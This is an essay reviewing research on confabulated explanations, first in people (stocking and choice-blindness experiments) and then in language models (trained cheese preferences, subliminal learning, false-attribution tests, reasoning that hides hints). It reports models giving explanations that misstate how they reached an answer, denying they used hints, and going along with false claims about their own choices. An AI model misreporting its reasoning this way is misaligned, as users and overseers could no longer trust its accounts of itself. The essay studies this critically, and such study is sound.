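Much of the criticism concerns what the researchers asked. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the stocking experiment fails at least one of their criteria for a fair test of awareness. One criterion, relevance, requires the question to be about the information that guided the decision. Position may not have been that information. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that shoppers may hold off choosing the first things they see, on the left, in favour of those they see later. If so, the order in which a shopper examined the stockings influenced her choice, and she could honestly deny that their place on the table had done so. This still wouldn't justify the reason she gave, because the last pair she examined was no softer than the others.

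*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) separates a decision from its psychological causes. On this view, the experiment shows that the shopper doesn't know what influenced her decision, but not that she is wrong about the decision itself, which is what introspection is supposed to reveal. She may accurately recall comparing the pairs and settling on one. Sandis similarly separates the consideration a person acts on from the influence behind it. Both defences allow that a shopper who says "I thought it was the best" may be right, but neither gives her grounds for ruling out the pair's position as an influence.

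In an early reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and that some of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed an experiment in which people judged a job applicant and then said how various facts about her had affected their judgement. The original researchers had found no sign in these reports that people had special access to their own mental processes, but Smith and Miller found clear evidence of it.

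Group averages can make accurate reports look wrong. Suppose the applicant spills coffee on the interviewer's desk. Half of the readers like her 2 points more because it makes her seem human, and the other half like her 2 points less, so the average effect is zero. If every reader correctly says that the coffee mattered, a researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that they are all mistaken. Smith and Miller recommended asking under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, instead of whether they have it at all.

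In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they speak during a task or very soon after it. When people are asked later why they did something, they often have to infer the answer because it involves more than they attended to. A shopper who talked aloud while handling the stockings might correctly report, "I'm on the last pair now and it feels nice." If an interviewer asked her a minute later why she had picked that pair, she would have to construct an explanation.

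Nisbett and Wilson had partly allowed for this. They admitted that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them mid-decision or coached them to observe it, but thought such procedures had little to do with everyday life. The two positions are therefore closer than they may look, although Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the debate as typical of how polarised opinion about introspection had become. In newer studies, people report how much weight they gave each feature of an option, and their reports have been more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's account would suggest.

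The debate about unconscious influence in general is unresolved. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree with Newell and Shanks that poor measures of awareness produce poor evidence, but think these critics understate the evidence that remains. They add that, given how the mind is organised, people probably sometimes use information they cannot report. Shanks and Newell reply in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making* that they dispute the common belief that unconscious influences often bias decisions.

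If Newell and Shanks are right, fewer causes go unnoticed than many psychologists have supposed. But people could still confabulate about causes they had noticed. The students in the detergent experiment remembered the word pairs, yet they explained their answers by citing the detergent their mothers used.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Another drawback of the stocking experiment is that it can expose false explanations only in a group. Position clearly affected the shoppers as a group, but nobody can prove that it affected any particular shopper. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observe that the original *Telling More Than We Can Know* had become one of the most cited articles in research on consciousness but had not produced a programme of experiments. They had designed one to fill that gap.

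*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the first of these experiments. The experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. He then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected face instead.

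Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Including reports in a later interview of having noticed something, the figure was still no more than 26 percent. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps but still missed most of them. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

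Most participants who missed a swap gave reasons for choosing a face they had actually turned down. Some mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say they had picked her for her dark hair. Dark hair could not have been the reason for the original choice, so the researchers could identify at least that part of the explanation as false for an individual participant on a single trial.

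A few explanations fitted the face originally chosen instead of the one in the participant's hand. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, reported choosing her because she smiled. That reason seems to have come from the actual choice, even though the photograph contradicted it. Many other answers were too general to classify, since a remark about a nice nose or personality could apply to either woman.

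Johansson and colleagues also compared explanations of swapped choices with those of choices they had left alone. Three raters who did not know which were which found hardly any differences, though one might expect some if people normally explain a choice by remembering how they made it. Both sets were equally emotional, detailed and confident, and people were no more likely to be lost for words or to laugh when the face was wrong. Explanations averaged 38 characters for swapped choices and 33 for the others. People did question their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5 percent of the explanations.

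The comparison shows that a listener could not have picked out the false explanations by how they sounded. It does not establish the more radical possibility, raised by the researchers, that people confabulate even when nobody has swapped anything, and that a truthful explanation is the exception that needs proof. A true explanation and a false one can be equally long and equally confident. The explanations were also very short, and 30 or 40 characters leave little room for a difference to show.

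Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the later interviews ruled out the possibility that some participants had noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to mention it. Relying on these interviews is slightly awkward because the experiment casts doubt on what people say about their own behaviour, but whether someone noticed a different face is a much simpler question than why they preferred it. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still fail to notice such changes when researchers take attention, engagement with the task and social pressure into account.

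The preferences may also have been too weak to be worth remembering, since nothing depended on which stranger a participant found prettier. Hall (2010) answered part of this objection by asking people to compare tastes and smells and then secretly switching the contents of the containers. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the two samples were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or mango and the aniseed drink Pernod. These experiments show that the effect does not depend on photographs, but choosing between two samples still matters little compared with choosing a friend.

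The participants also differ from an amnesic patient. They had seen the original face a few seconds earlier and knew that they had made a choice, but the experimenter had misled them about which face they chose. Unlike David, who really did prefer the kind person, a participant in a swapped trial starts her explanation from a false premise, much as HW did when he explained how a man married for four months could have four children. The participant's mistake is more reasonable than HW's, because the experimenter has just handed her what looks like proof of her choice.

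Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, suggest why the participant in the original experiment accepted the wrong face. In their study, people who obtained the face they wanted through a movement they had not intended rejected it with great confidence. They seem to have judged their choice partly by whether their hand had moved as they intended. In the original experiment, the participant pointed where she intended and received the wrong face only afterwards.

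## What language models say when asked why they prefer something

When asked which of two things they prefer and then why, language models usually give a reason. It is hard to tell whether a commercial model's reason is right, because almost anything in its training could have produced the preference. Several researchers have avoided this problem by training a preference into a model themselves and then asking the model to explain it.

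### Three explanations for one taste in cheese

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to like mild cheddar, American cheese, cream cheese, low-moisture mozzarella, Colby and Monterey Jack, and to dislike Appenzeller, Parmigiano-Reggiano, Roquefort, Brie de Meaux, Époisses and Stilton. The model had no such preference before this training.

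The researchers trained three versions, each on a different constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave. All three constitutions contained the same lists of cheeses and the same four other rules, one of which was to favour America. They differed mainly in the reasons they gave:

- The *bare rules* gave no reasons.
- The *assigned rules* told the model to follow each rule simply because the constitution assigned it.
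- The *value-grounded rules* derived everything from loyalty to America. Colby deserved support as an American invention, for example, while buying Roquefort sent money and prestige to France.

Training had three stages. The researchers first fine-tuned each version on roughly 13,000 to 14,000 invented documents that described a model following the constitution. They then fine-tuned it on answers that gpt-oss-20b had written with the constitution in its context window. They left the constitution out of these examples so that the model would learn to answer the same way without seeing it. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer against the constitution. After training, all three versions chose a listed cheese almost every time.

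To test the preference, Khursheed and colleagues paired each of six liked cheeses with each of six disliked ones, in both orders and with five wordings, for a total of 360 questions. Some asked which cheese the model preferred, and others which it would recommend to a friend or put on a cheese board. After each answer, the researchers asked for a reason, in wordings ranging from "Why?" to "What makes you lean that way?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the explanations by whether their main reason was the constitution, benefits to America, or anything else. A model from another developer re-sorted a sample of 300 explanations, and the two models agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

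Khursheed and colleagues show the share of each answer type in a chart, without percentages, and describe the pattern in words. Each version explained its choices in the way its constitution would lead one to expect:

| Version | Main type of explanation | Why Monterey Jack and not Époisses? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | Mostly other reasons | It is mild, lightly sharp and "melts beautifully" |
| Assigned rules | The constitution | Rule 3 assigns the model a fixed preference |
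| Value-grounded rules | Benefits to America | It keeps money, jobs and dairy technology in America |

The "other reasons" category includes answers that cited ordinary features of the cheese, answers that gave no clear reason, and answers in which the model said it had no personal preferences. The result therefore doesn't show how often the bare-rules version mentioned flavour or texture.

Its answer about Monterey Jack is still a good example of a confabulated reason. The researchers chose the six liked cheeses because they are more common in America, not because they melt well. Brie melts well too, but the model almost always passed it over. Under the bare rules, the model was also supposed to describe taste, texture and aroma without treating them as grounds for preference, so its training had discouraged the answer it gave. The model began its explanation by saying that it was a fan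 of Monterey Jack, which is a claim about its own preference, even though the user had asked which cheese to recommend to a friend and melting well is a sensible thing to tell a friend.

The researchers also asked the three versions to choose between American and foreign companies. The bare-rules version did cite benefits to America to explain these choices, but only after the reinforcement learning. According to the bare rules, the model wanted American products to succeed, so it could find a reason for preferring IBM to Fujitsu in the rule itself, whereas the rule about cheese contained only two lists.

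### When training rewards the explanation

Unlike David, the patient who approached kind people without knowing why, the assigned-rules version seems to have named the origin of its preference, or something close to it. The preference did come from training on a constitution, but the version's training had also rewarded that answer.

Under the assigned rules, a model asked why it did or preferred something was to name the rule that applied, and "My constitution says so" was the complete answer. Under the value-grounded rules, it was to answer from its loyalty to America, for example by saying that it preferred the cheese that kept American dairies running.

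During reinforcement learning, each of the 60 steps included two questions about why the model behaved as it did, and the model answered each one 16 times, for a total of 1,920 answers. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it gave the reason that the constitution prescribed, broke none of the rules and was helpful, and 0 otherwise. Khursheed and colleagues left these questions out for the bare-rules version because its constitution gave no reasons to reward.

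The model had already learned the same explanation from the invented documents. One of them, written for the assigned-rules version, stated that the model's cheese preferences were assigned directly and did not come from any analysis of taste or quality. The model was like a child whose parents teach her to take off her shoes indoors and to tell visitors "It's a rule in our house." Her explanation is true, but she could give it without remembering her parents ever teaching her the rule.

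If the researchers had instilled the same taste in cheese but rewarded the answer "Because I grew up next to a dairy in Vermont," the model would probably have learned to say that too. The judge compared answers with the constitution, not with a record of how the weights had changed. The assigned-rules version gave a true answer because the people who wrote its constitution had put a true one in it.

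The true answer isn't necessarily confabulated. The model was trained on thousands of documents stating that it had a constitution with a rule about cheese, and someone who repeats what reliable sources have told him has some grounds for saying it. But the answer is not evidence that the model remembers its training or can detect its effects.

The value-grounded version's explanation is harder to assess. The constitution justified the preference by appealing to American interests, which may or may not have become the model's actual basis for choosing. According to the constitution, the model would think better of a foreign cheese if production moved to Wisconsin. A researcher could tell the model that Stilton production had moved there and see whether it began to choose Stilton. If it did, the explanation would be right about what now affects the choice, even though the model had learned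 it as a line to recite.

The comparison with the bare-rules version also cannot show how much the rewards for explanations shaped the reasons each version gave, because the three versions differed in their documents and example answers as well. The experiment shows only that training as a whole shaped those reasons.

### Preferences learned from unrelated data

If a model's training never mentioned a preference, the model can't have learned its explanation for that preference as a set answer. Such cases occur in subliminal learning, where one model picks up a preference from another by training on text unrelated to that preference.

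In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) studied the effect in models that take in images as well as text. They trained a teacher model to choose the picture of a panda whenever there was one. They then showed it images of coloured shapes and had it count the shapes and write eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. Four shapes, for example, called for numbers between 25 and 49. They trained a student model, a fresh copy of the original model, on 8,000 of these images with the teacher's numbers. They trained a control student on the same images with numbers from a teacher that had no preference for pandas.

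The researchers then showed both students six animals and asked questions such as which image they would keep. The student chose the panda 40.4 percent of the time, and the control chose it 30.5 percent of the time. This was the largest effect they found. The effect was much weaker for some other animals and models, and the difference for pandas shrank to 1.6 percentage points when the researchers generated the numbers another way.

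Hatami and colleagues also asked the teacher, the student and the control student to explain their choices. They removed the animal names from the explanations and measured how many words each student's explanation shared with the teacher's. In the 334 cases where all three models had chosen the same image, the student scored 14.5 out of 100 for shared words and the control scored 8.8. The student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168 cases, the control's was closer in 71, and the other 95 were ties. The student had never seen any of the teacher's explanations.

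A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose training raised two of the teacher's weights, increasing one that favours pandas by 1 and one that favours the word "gentle" by 0.5. Because the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, training on the teacher's numbers may push it in the same direction, say a fifth as far. Its two weights then rise by 0.2 and 0.1. The student chooses pandas and says "gentle" more often, but neither change caused the other.

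Hatami and colleagues point out that shared wording doesn't show whether the teacher's reasoning passed to the student or whether the student's explanations were accurate. But the two students' training differed only in the numbers, so if this student explained its preference by how pandas look, it would leave out what had made it like them more than the control did. The students in Johnsrude's experiment similarly said that a pattern looked like a nerve cell and did not mention the food that had come with it.

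Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on fewer than a hundred examples in which a user asked for its favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South and the other teams from coastal states. Terry expected each copy to drift towards the politics of its region, but both changed in similar ways that were neither clearly liberal nor clearly conservative. For example, the original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, while both copies occasionally gave it a 1.

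Terry then asked the copies to explain their most surprising ratings, 50 times for each rating. Some explanations supported the rating, some contradicted it, and some were gibberish. After rating gay marriage 1, the Southern copy sometimes said it had chosen 1 to show that it did not support gay marriage. At other times it said that marriage equality was a basic human right, or that its answer should have been 9. None of the explanations Terry quotes mentions sport.

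The last of these replies may be the most accurate. Terry collected the explanations by inserting the number into the conversation as if the model had just given it. If the model would have answered 1 only occasionally, it hardly had a preference to explain, and when it said it should have answered 9, it may have been describing its usual answer. Terry also notes that the fine-tuned copies had become less coherent in general, so their odd explanations are weak evidence about self-knowledge.

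Other fine-tuned models have given more fluent arguments. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of ideological side effects, presents extreme examples from models trained on harmless material about a single topic. When asked about transgender people, a model trained on writing about classical music based its argument on the sex chromosomes in human cells. Nobody had asked it where its view came from, but someone who read only the argument would look for the view's source in biology rather than in the training material.

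### Defending a choice that someone else reports

Terry's method resembles a choice-blindness experiment, since the model had to explain, as if it were its own, an answer that the researcher had supplied. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports such experiments on both people and models.

Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of replies written by an AI. For each pair, they read part of a conversation and picked the better reply, as annotators do when developers collect human preferences for training. On four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply the worker had rejected, labeled in a heading as their selection, and asked them to justify it. The reply they had chosen was no longer on the screen.

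Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none of their four. One worker had chosen a reply that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed a confused reply in which Lucifer was itself a planet, and the worker praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu had language models sort the justifications by which reply they drew on, and then checked the results:

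| What the worker wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the reply they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the reply on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave general praise that would fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

The figure of 91 percent therefore overstates how much people invented. Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly described the wrong reply, and more described the right one. Wu takes the descriptions of the right reply as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler explanation is that these workers wrote down what they had been thinking a moment earlier, without rereading the text. If so, they had good grounds for their reasons and only failed to notice which reply was on the screen.

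Many workers may also have had only weak preferences, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels just 56 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Nine workers noticed the trick without objecting to any swap, and described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu mainly worries about how unreliable choices affect the models that developers train on them. Developers often use such choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer and then scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. When Wu reversed about 16 percent of the choices in a public dataset, the gap between a small reward model's scores for preferred and rejected replies halved. Halving the gap for a larger reward model took about 33 percent. The usual measure of accuracy barely reflected the damage, since it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed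 a tenth of the choices. When Wu reversed half, picking the reply with the highest score was no better than picking at random.

A developer could thus train a model to have preferences that no annotator held, without the usual test revealing it. But the experiment doesn't show that a sixth of real labels are wrong, because Wu's workers had already chosen before the swap, and annotators don't face swaps in ordinary work.

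Fifteen language models then each compared 200 pairs of replies. After a model had chosen one reply and given its reasons, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent.

Most of the models did far better than the workers, but they had an advantage. Each model's first answer, with its reasons, was still in the context window, so the model could compare what Wu said with what it had written, while the workers had no such record.

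Wu therefore repeated the test but allowed the models to give only a letter, A or B, as their first answer. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7 percent of the false attributions, up from 1.5 percent when its reasons were in view. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six rejected nearly all the false attributions in both tests. The letter was still in the conversation, so accepting a false attribution meant, for example, writing "B" and then agreeing one message later that it had preferred A. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have relied on its written reasons and not on any other trace of having chosen.

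Wu suggests that the models that kept rejecting the false attributions looked at the two replies again. A model can reject a false attribution this way without remembering its choice. Its weights have not changed and both replies are still in its context, so if it compares them again, it will probably reach the same conclusion. A person who did this would be inferring her choice rather than remembering it.

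When a model did accept a false attribution, its explanation could be as fluent as a human participant's. In an early trial, DeepSeek-V3 chose reply B, saying that B tried to steer the discussion towards practical steps, and called reply A unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu told it that it had preferred A, it called A focused, clear and relevant and said that B introduced a confusing tangent.

The model may have been going along with the user. In another test, Wu named the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. About half of the thirteen models with clean data abandoned their choice under this mild pressure in more than about nine cases out of ten. Yet many of these models had corrected Wu when he calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, so they could evidently tell what they had chosen.

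Models also accepted more false attributions when their first choice differed from the human annotators' choice. Wu treats this disagreement as a sign of weak preference, but the measure is indirect, because a model may strongly prefer a reply that most people dislike. The fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Where plausible explanations come from

Models could produce plausible explanations in at least three ways, which may well work together. They can imitate the explanations people write, repeat reasons that belong to a trained character, or infer a reason from the conversation.

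The clearest evidence of imitation comes from arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

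Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It had to learn to add without instructions, because few people write down how they add in their heads, but it could learn to explain addition by imitating the many explanations people have written. Nothing in this process would make the explanation match the calculation. The tracing method captures only part of what happens inside a model, so the researchers may have missed some steps, but the mismatch is clear enough. The schoolbook method is a wrong account of what the model did, though it does justify the answer, which may be all some users want when they ask.

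The same could happen with preferences. Many people have written that they like a cheese because it melts well, but hardly anyone has written that they like it because a developer adjusted their weights. A model that learned to explain preferences by imitating people would therefore talk about melting, as the bare-rules version did.

Researchers found such mismatches before they could trace a model's calculations. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put examples into the prompt that nudged a model towards wrong answers. In Terry's summary, the model reasoned its way to those answers without mentioning what had influenced it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), a study of what models leave out, treats this as the founding demonstration for modern language models. It adds that later models, trained to reason at length before answering, sometimes used a hint in a question to answer it while denying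 they had seen one.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares stated and revealed preferences, reports a similar omission in a choice between dating partners. When the researchers changed the chooser from a man to a woman, a GPT model switched from favouring looks to favouring financial success. It cited practical compatibility as the reason for the new choice and did not mention the change of gender.

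In both studies, the model could have found the influence in its context window, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could see the position of the stockings. A preference that comes from training is harder to explain, because the conversation may contain no evidence of its cause. But these results suggest that even a full record of the cause would not guarantee an accurate explanation.

Training a model to play a character can give it stock reasons for its preferences, such as "My constitution says so." Terry's original model nearly always defended its political ratings, and it tended to begin by saying that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions or feelings. That doesn't explain well why it rated gay marriage 9 out of 9 with near certainty. A developer who wants a model to sound neutral may train it to say such things whether or not its answers are neutral.

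Some explanations seem to come from the conversation. The bare-rules version recommended Monterey Jack, saying that the cheese was mild and slightly sharp, and that it melted beautifully. When the researchers asked why, it said almost the same thing. It could have produced the second answer just by rereading the first.

Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* why a later answer of this kind is weak evidence of what came before it. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and to reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. If the software always picks the most likely next word until that last question, every repetition of the game reaches the question in the same state. If it then picks the final word partly at random, the model may answer 7 in one game and 3 in another.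 No game can have had its own secret number beforehand, because the games were identical until the model answered.

Shkolnikov applies the same argument to explanations. A model may first produce a reason when someone asks for it, after the choice is already part of the text it is working from. The preference can still exist beforehand. The cheese models chose the listed cheeses so consistently across 360 questions that they must have had some stable tendency to do so, though the reasons they gave may have been new.

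Text can also change what models report about themselves when nothing else has changed. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task in which a program rejected everything they submitted. At each step, the models had to rate how unpleasant their current state was from 1 to 7. They could use a tool that was described as clearing any strain and resetting their processing, but it had no effect on the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of them completed the task. A tool that only reported the system's status changed the ratings less.

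Szeider also ran a test that kept the soothing description but had the tool return a neutral message. The ratings fell by 1.29 points, so the description alone was enough to produce the effect. As Szeider acknowledges, the models may have been accurately reporting an internal state that the description had altered. But the ratings also fit a simpler explanation, in which the models read that the tool brings relief and inferred that they should report feeling better.

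A reason that a model infers from the conversation can be correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to one of the adults. Lee then told the models the truth and asked them to explain their guesses. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations.

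That diagnosis is probably right, since DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of the 42 sessions where Lee gave no background information. But anyone who saw the three answers, the wrong guesses and the true ages could have made the same diagnosis. The model was also the least accurate of the six in those sessions and the most confident. It could describe the mistake well after seeing the correct answers, but this is weak evidence about whether it knew what it was doing when it guessed.

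A model would have less need to infer things about itself if it could know them more directly. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models for such direct knowledge. They asked each model questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from how well they matched those of very similar models. The models often answered correctly, but apparently without any special access to their own workings. They were tested on knowledge of grammar, not preferences, and some models do learn to describe tendencies that training gave them.

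None of this explains why a model gives a reason instead of saying that it doesn't know. Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model say by default that it has too little information. When a question is about someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a signal that the name is familiar suppresses this default and the model answers. The signal can also suppress the default when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. Moscovitch's patient made a similar mistake when he confabulated about landmarks he only half recognised. A question about why one likes pandas or cheddar also concerns familiar things, so it might suppress the default in the same way, though Anthropic's examples concerned facts about people and not the model's preferences.

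Training can also penalise a model for admitting ignorance. In the cheese experiment, the judge marked an answer as a violation if the user had asked why and the model gave no reason, but only for the assigned-rules and value-grounded versions. The bare-rules version never faced that penalty and still gave a reason, saying that Monterey Jack melts beautifully.

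## How an accurate account of one's reasons is told from an invented one

An invented reason can sound just like an accurate one, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to compare the reason with something besides the speaker's words.

Researchers have five main ways to tell an accurate account of a speaker's reasons from an invented one. They can change the feature the speaker cites and see whether the choice changes, or change a cause the speaker may have missed. They can also ask an outsider to guess the reasons, use the stated reasons to predict new choices, or look for evidence inside the brain or network. A speaker can pass some of these tests with a lucky guess.

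### Changing the stated reason or the suspected cause

In an invented example, a developer trains two copies of a model to prefer the cheeses on a list. The lists are identical except that Havarti is only on the first copy's list. A researcher asks each copy 200 times to choose between Havarti and Brie, and in half of the questions she adds that the dairy makes this Havarti for grilling, so it won't melt. When she asks the first copy why it prefers Havarti, it says, "It melts well." The table shows how many times out of 100 each copy chooses Havarti:

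| | Havarti melts | Havarti does not melt |
|---|---|---|
| On the trained list | 96 | 95 |
| Not on the list | 41 | 39 |

The stated reason fails the test, because the first copy chooses Havarti almost as often when the cheese won't melt. Being on the list passes, because Havarti is chosen about 55 fewer times in 100 when it is left off. The model's explanation that it chose Havarti for the way it melts was therefore wrong.

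A real reason can also fail this test. Suppose a man turns down a flat that is damp and noisy, when either fault alone would have put him off. If the landlord fixes the damp, the man still refuses, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the damp never mattered. She can avoid this mistake by removing the faults one at a time and then together. Changing one feature may also suggest a change in another. If the first copy had stopped choosing Havarti that doesn't melt, it might have done so because it inferred that the cheese was of poor quality.

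A reason that passes the test is correct, but the speaker may still have guessed it. Researchers can also test a cause only if somebody suspects it. The researcher in the example knew about the list, whereas Nisbett and Wilson came across the effect of position by accident. A shopper who has already chosen one pair of stockings also can't choose again as if for the first time. A model can answer the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations, so researchers can test its reasons much more thoroughly than a person's.

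Interpreting the result also requires distinguishing a person's impression from the cue that produced it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) points out that someone who prefers one chatbot's answer "because it was helpful" may be describing her impression accurately. If a researcher shortens the answer and she no longer prefers it, he has found a cue behind that impression, but he hasn't shown that she was wrong about finding the answer helpful.

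### Measuring how much each feature counts

Most choices depend on several features at once, and people may be right about which features mattered but wrong about how much. Psychologists measure this by treating the value of an option as a weighted sum:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the option's score on one feature, usually scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. The person picks the option with the higher total.

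Suppose a woman choosing a flat gives a weight of 80 to quiet, 40 to size and 0 to the kitchen. Flat A scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 on these features, so its value is 72 + 12 + 0 = 84. Flat B scores 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0, so its value is 32 + 36 + 0 = 68, and she chooses A. A researcher who sees enough of her choices can work out the weights that fit them best from the choices alone. He then asks her what weights she used and calculates the correlation between the two sets. If she reports 60, 50 and 10, the correlation is 0.94, and if she reports 10, 50 and 60, it is −0.94. Doubling every number she reports would not change the correlation, because it depends only on the weights' relative sizes.

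*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that used this method, each of which recruited 300 Americans. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two real films, with nine features of each option laid out in a table. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to explain it afterwards. In the film study, participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen, which gave them some reason to choose carefully.

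The correlation between a person's reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without such people, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants also said whether they had used each of three common shortcuts, such as deciding on one feature alone. Between 35 and 47 percent were right about all three, compared with the one in six expected by chance.

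This was far better than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. But individual participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves, explained the differences.

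These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues showed participants every feature they asked about and named it. A participant could have reported all nine weights correctly without knowing that she favoured whichever home came first. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of features that nobody spells out, and propose repeating the study with subtle visual cues known to sway choices.

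People may also know their priorities without being able to put numbers on them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants decided which patients should receive a kidney. Many said that weighing the patients' features came closest to what they had done or tried to do, but they could give only relative weights. The reasons they gave while deciding seemed to reveal more about how they chose.

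### Asking an outsider to guess

A person can report her weights correctly without any special knowledge of her own mind. She may know what most people want in a home, or she may look back over her choices and notice that she always took the quieter home. The observer test checks whether an outsider can use the same methods to estimate her weights as accurately as she does.

Morris and colleagues recruited two more groups and paired each new participant with someone from the earlier studies. These observers saw all of the other person's choices and had to work out the weights behind them. Only the observers earned extra pay for accuracy, but the people who had made the choices still did better. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

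The observers were fairly accurate too, so some of what people know about their choices needs no introspection. The rest might come from ordinary private information. For example, a woman may remember that she has always hated small flats, which her observer can't know. Morris and colleagues found two signs against this explanation, though neither rules it out. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging in ways such as age and background.

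The observer test, which compares a speaker's account of their reasons with an observer's guess, is more informative when the speaker is more accurate than when both are equally accurate. Any bystander could say why a man dislikes a stranger who hit him, but that doesn't mean the man is guessing at his own reason.

Some apparent successes by language models fail this test. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares privileged access to the way a person knows she is hungry without watching her own behaviour. It describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and correctly reported the temperature used, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more or less random. The report did not show introspection, because it followed the style of the sentence, and another model that read the same sentence could judge the temperature equally well.

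### Models with random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which general knowledge would be of no help to an outsider guessing a chooser's reasons. They trained two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The researchers drew each character's weights for five features at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

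The models learned the preferences well. The weights behind their new choices correlated with the random weights they had been taught at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, but their reports still had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were using. When the original models, which had not learned the preferences, were asked the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

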